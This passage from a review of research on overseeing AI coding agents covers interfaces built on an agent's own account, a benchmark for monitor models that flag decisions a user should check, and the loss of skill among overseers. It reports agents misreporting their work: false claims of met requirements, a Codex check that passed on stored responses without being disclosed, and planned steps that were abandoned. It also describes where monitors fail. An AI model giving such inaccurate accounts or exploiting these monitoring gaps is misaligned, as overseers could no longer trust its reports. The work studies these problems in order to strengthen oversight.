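People made two more correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. They found the errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271.

The change in confidence matters more. With the old interface, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt gave them a reason to look again. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. Each figure for wrongly accepted answers comes from only 11 judgments, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

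The researchers wrote the interface's notes by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the interface made that account easier to read without correcting its errors. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface displayed a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks helped raise confidence.

### Tying the account to the log

A better tick would depend on the log of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that an interface link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and flag any outcome that has no such action. The interface would then flag "All tests pass" if the agent never ran a test.

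In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues test a second language model, the monitor, that picks out decisions the user should check rather than correcting the agent's report. The monitor reads the record and cites the evidence for each decision it picks. Before that, an ordinary program groups each user request with the actions the agent took in response and what the agent then told the user, so that the monitor can compare them directly.

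Part of their benchmark uses 100 real sessions from the same collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. In each one, the user eventually objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection, and has to name the decision the user should check and cite one or two pieces of evidence. Two other language models score how well its answer matches the reference decision, from 0 to 1. A simple rule checks whether it cited at least one correct piece of evidence. The arrows go from the raw record to the grouped one:

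| Monitor | Match with the right decision | Cited correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 → 0.49 | 55% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 48% → 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 55% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.26 → 0.28 | 34% → 37% |

Grouping improved the evidence score for all eight models tested and the decision score for seven, but even the best monitors cited none of the right evidence in 39% of sessions. When monitors read the raw record, the average evidence score over three models fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. Monitors therefore do worst on the sessions that a developer is least able to read in full.

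Another part of the benchmark shows why a true report may not be enough. Sun and colleagues altered five behaviours in each of 100 software projects in ways that the existing tests did not catch, so a report of "All tests pass" would be accurate for all of them. With the grouped view, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.43 to 0.57, but its score for understanding what had changed stayed at 0.60.

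For the 100 real sessions, the monitor's instructions stated that every session contained a decision worth checking, so the scores don't measure how often it would raise false alarms about good work. The reference decisions come from users' objections, which leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. The benchmark also scores only the monitors, so it can't show whether developers would make better decisions with their help.

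Sun and colleagues also connected their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for five research tasks with known problems. In one, a check of an online service had passed using stored responses, without contacting the service. Codex did not mention this on its own, but with the added review it told the user that the connection remained unverified. Such evidence can show what an agent did and whether its claims about its actions are true, but, like the rescue robots' logs, it can't show why the agent chose those actions.

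### When overseers lose practice

Even a report with good evidence needs a reader who can judge it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens this ability, because an overseer who approves one request after another stops looking closely, and a developer who no longer writes code gets less practice at spotting bad code. They build on the "irony of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

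Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers used shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan. This is risky because agents in the coding sessions abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Still, much of the evidence on declining skill comes from people's own accounts and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The paper reviews existing research and does not follow a group of overseers over time, so how quickly people lose the ability to supervise agents remains uncertain. It also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they happen.

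Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute where Passi works, argues that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents. Users may then take the blame for failures that the builders could have prevented.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Her confidence does not show whether she would. In the browser study, a reviewer who felt fairly sure of an answer could easily have missed the error, and only the researchers, who knew which answers were wrong, could tell.
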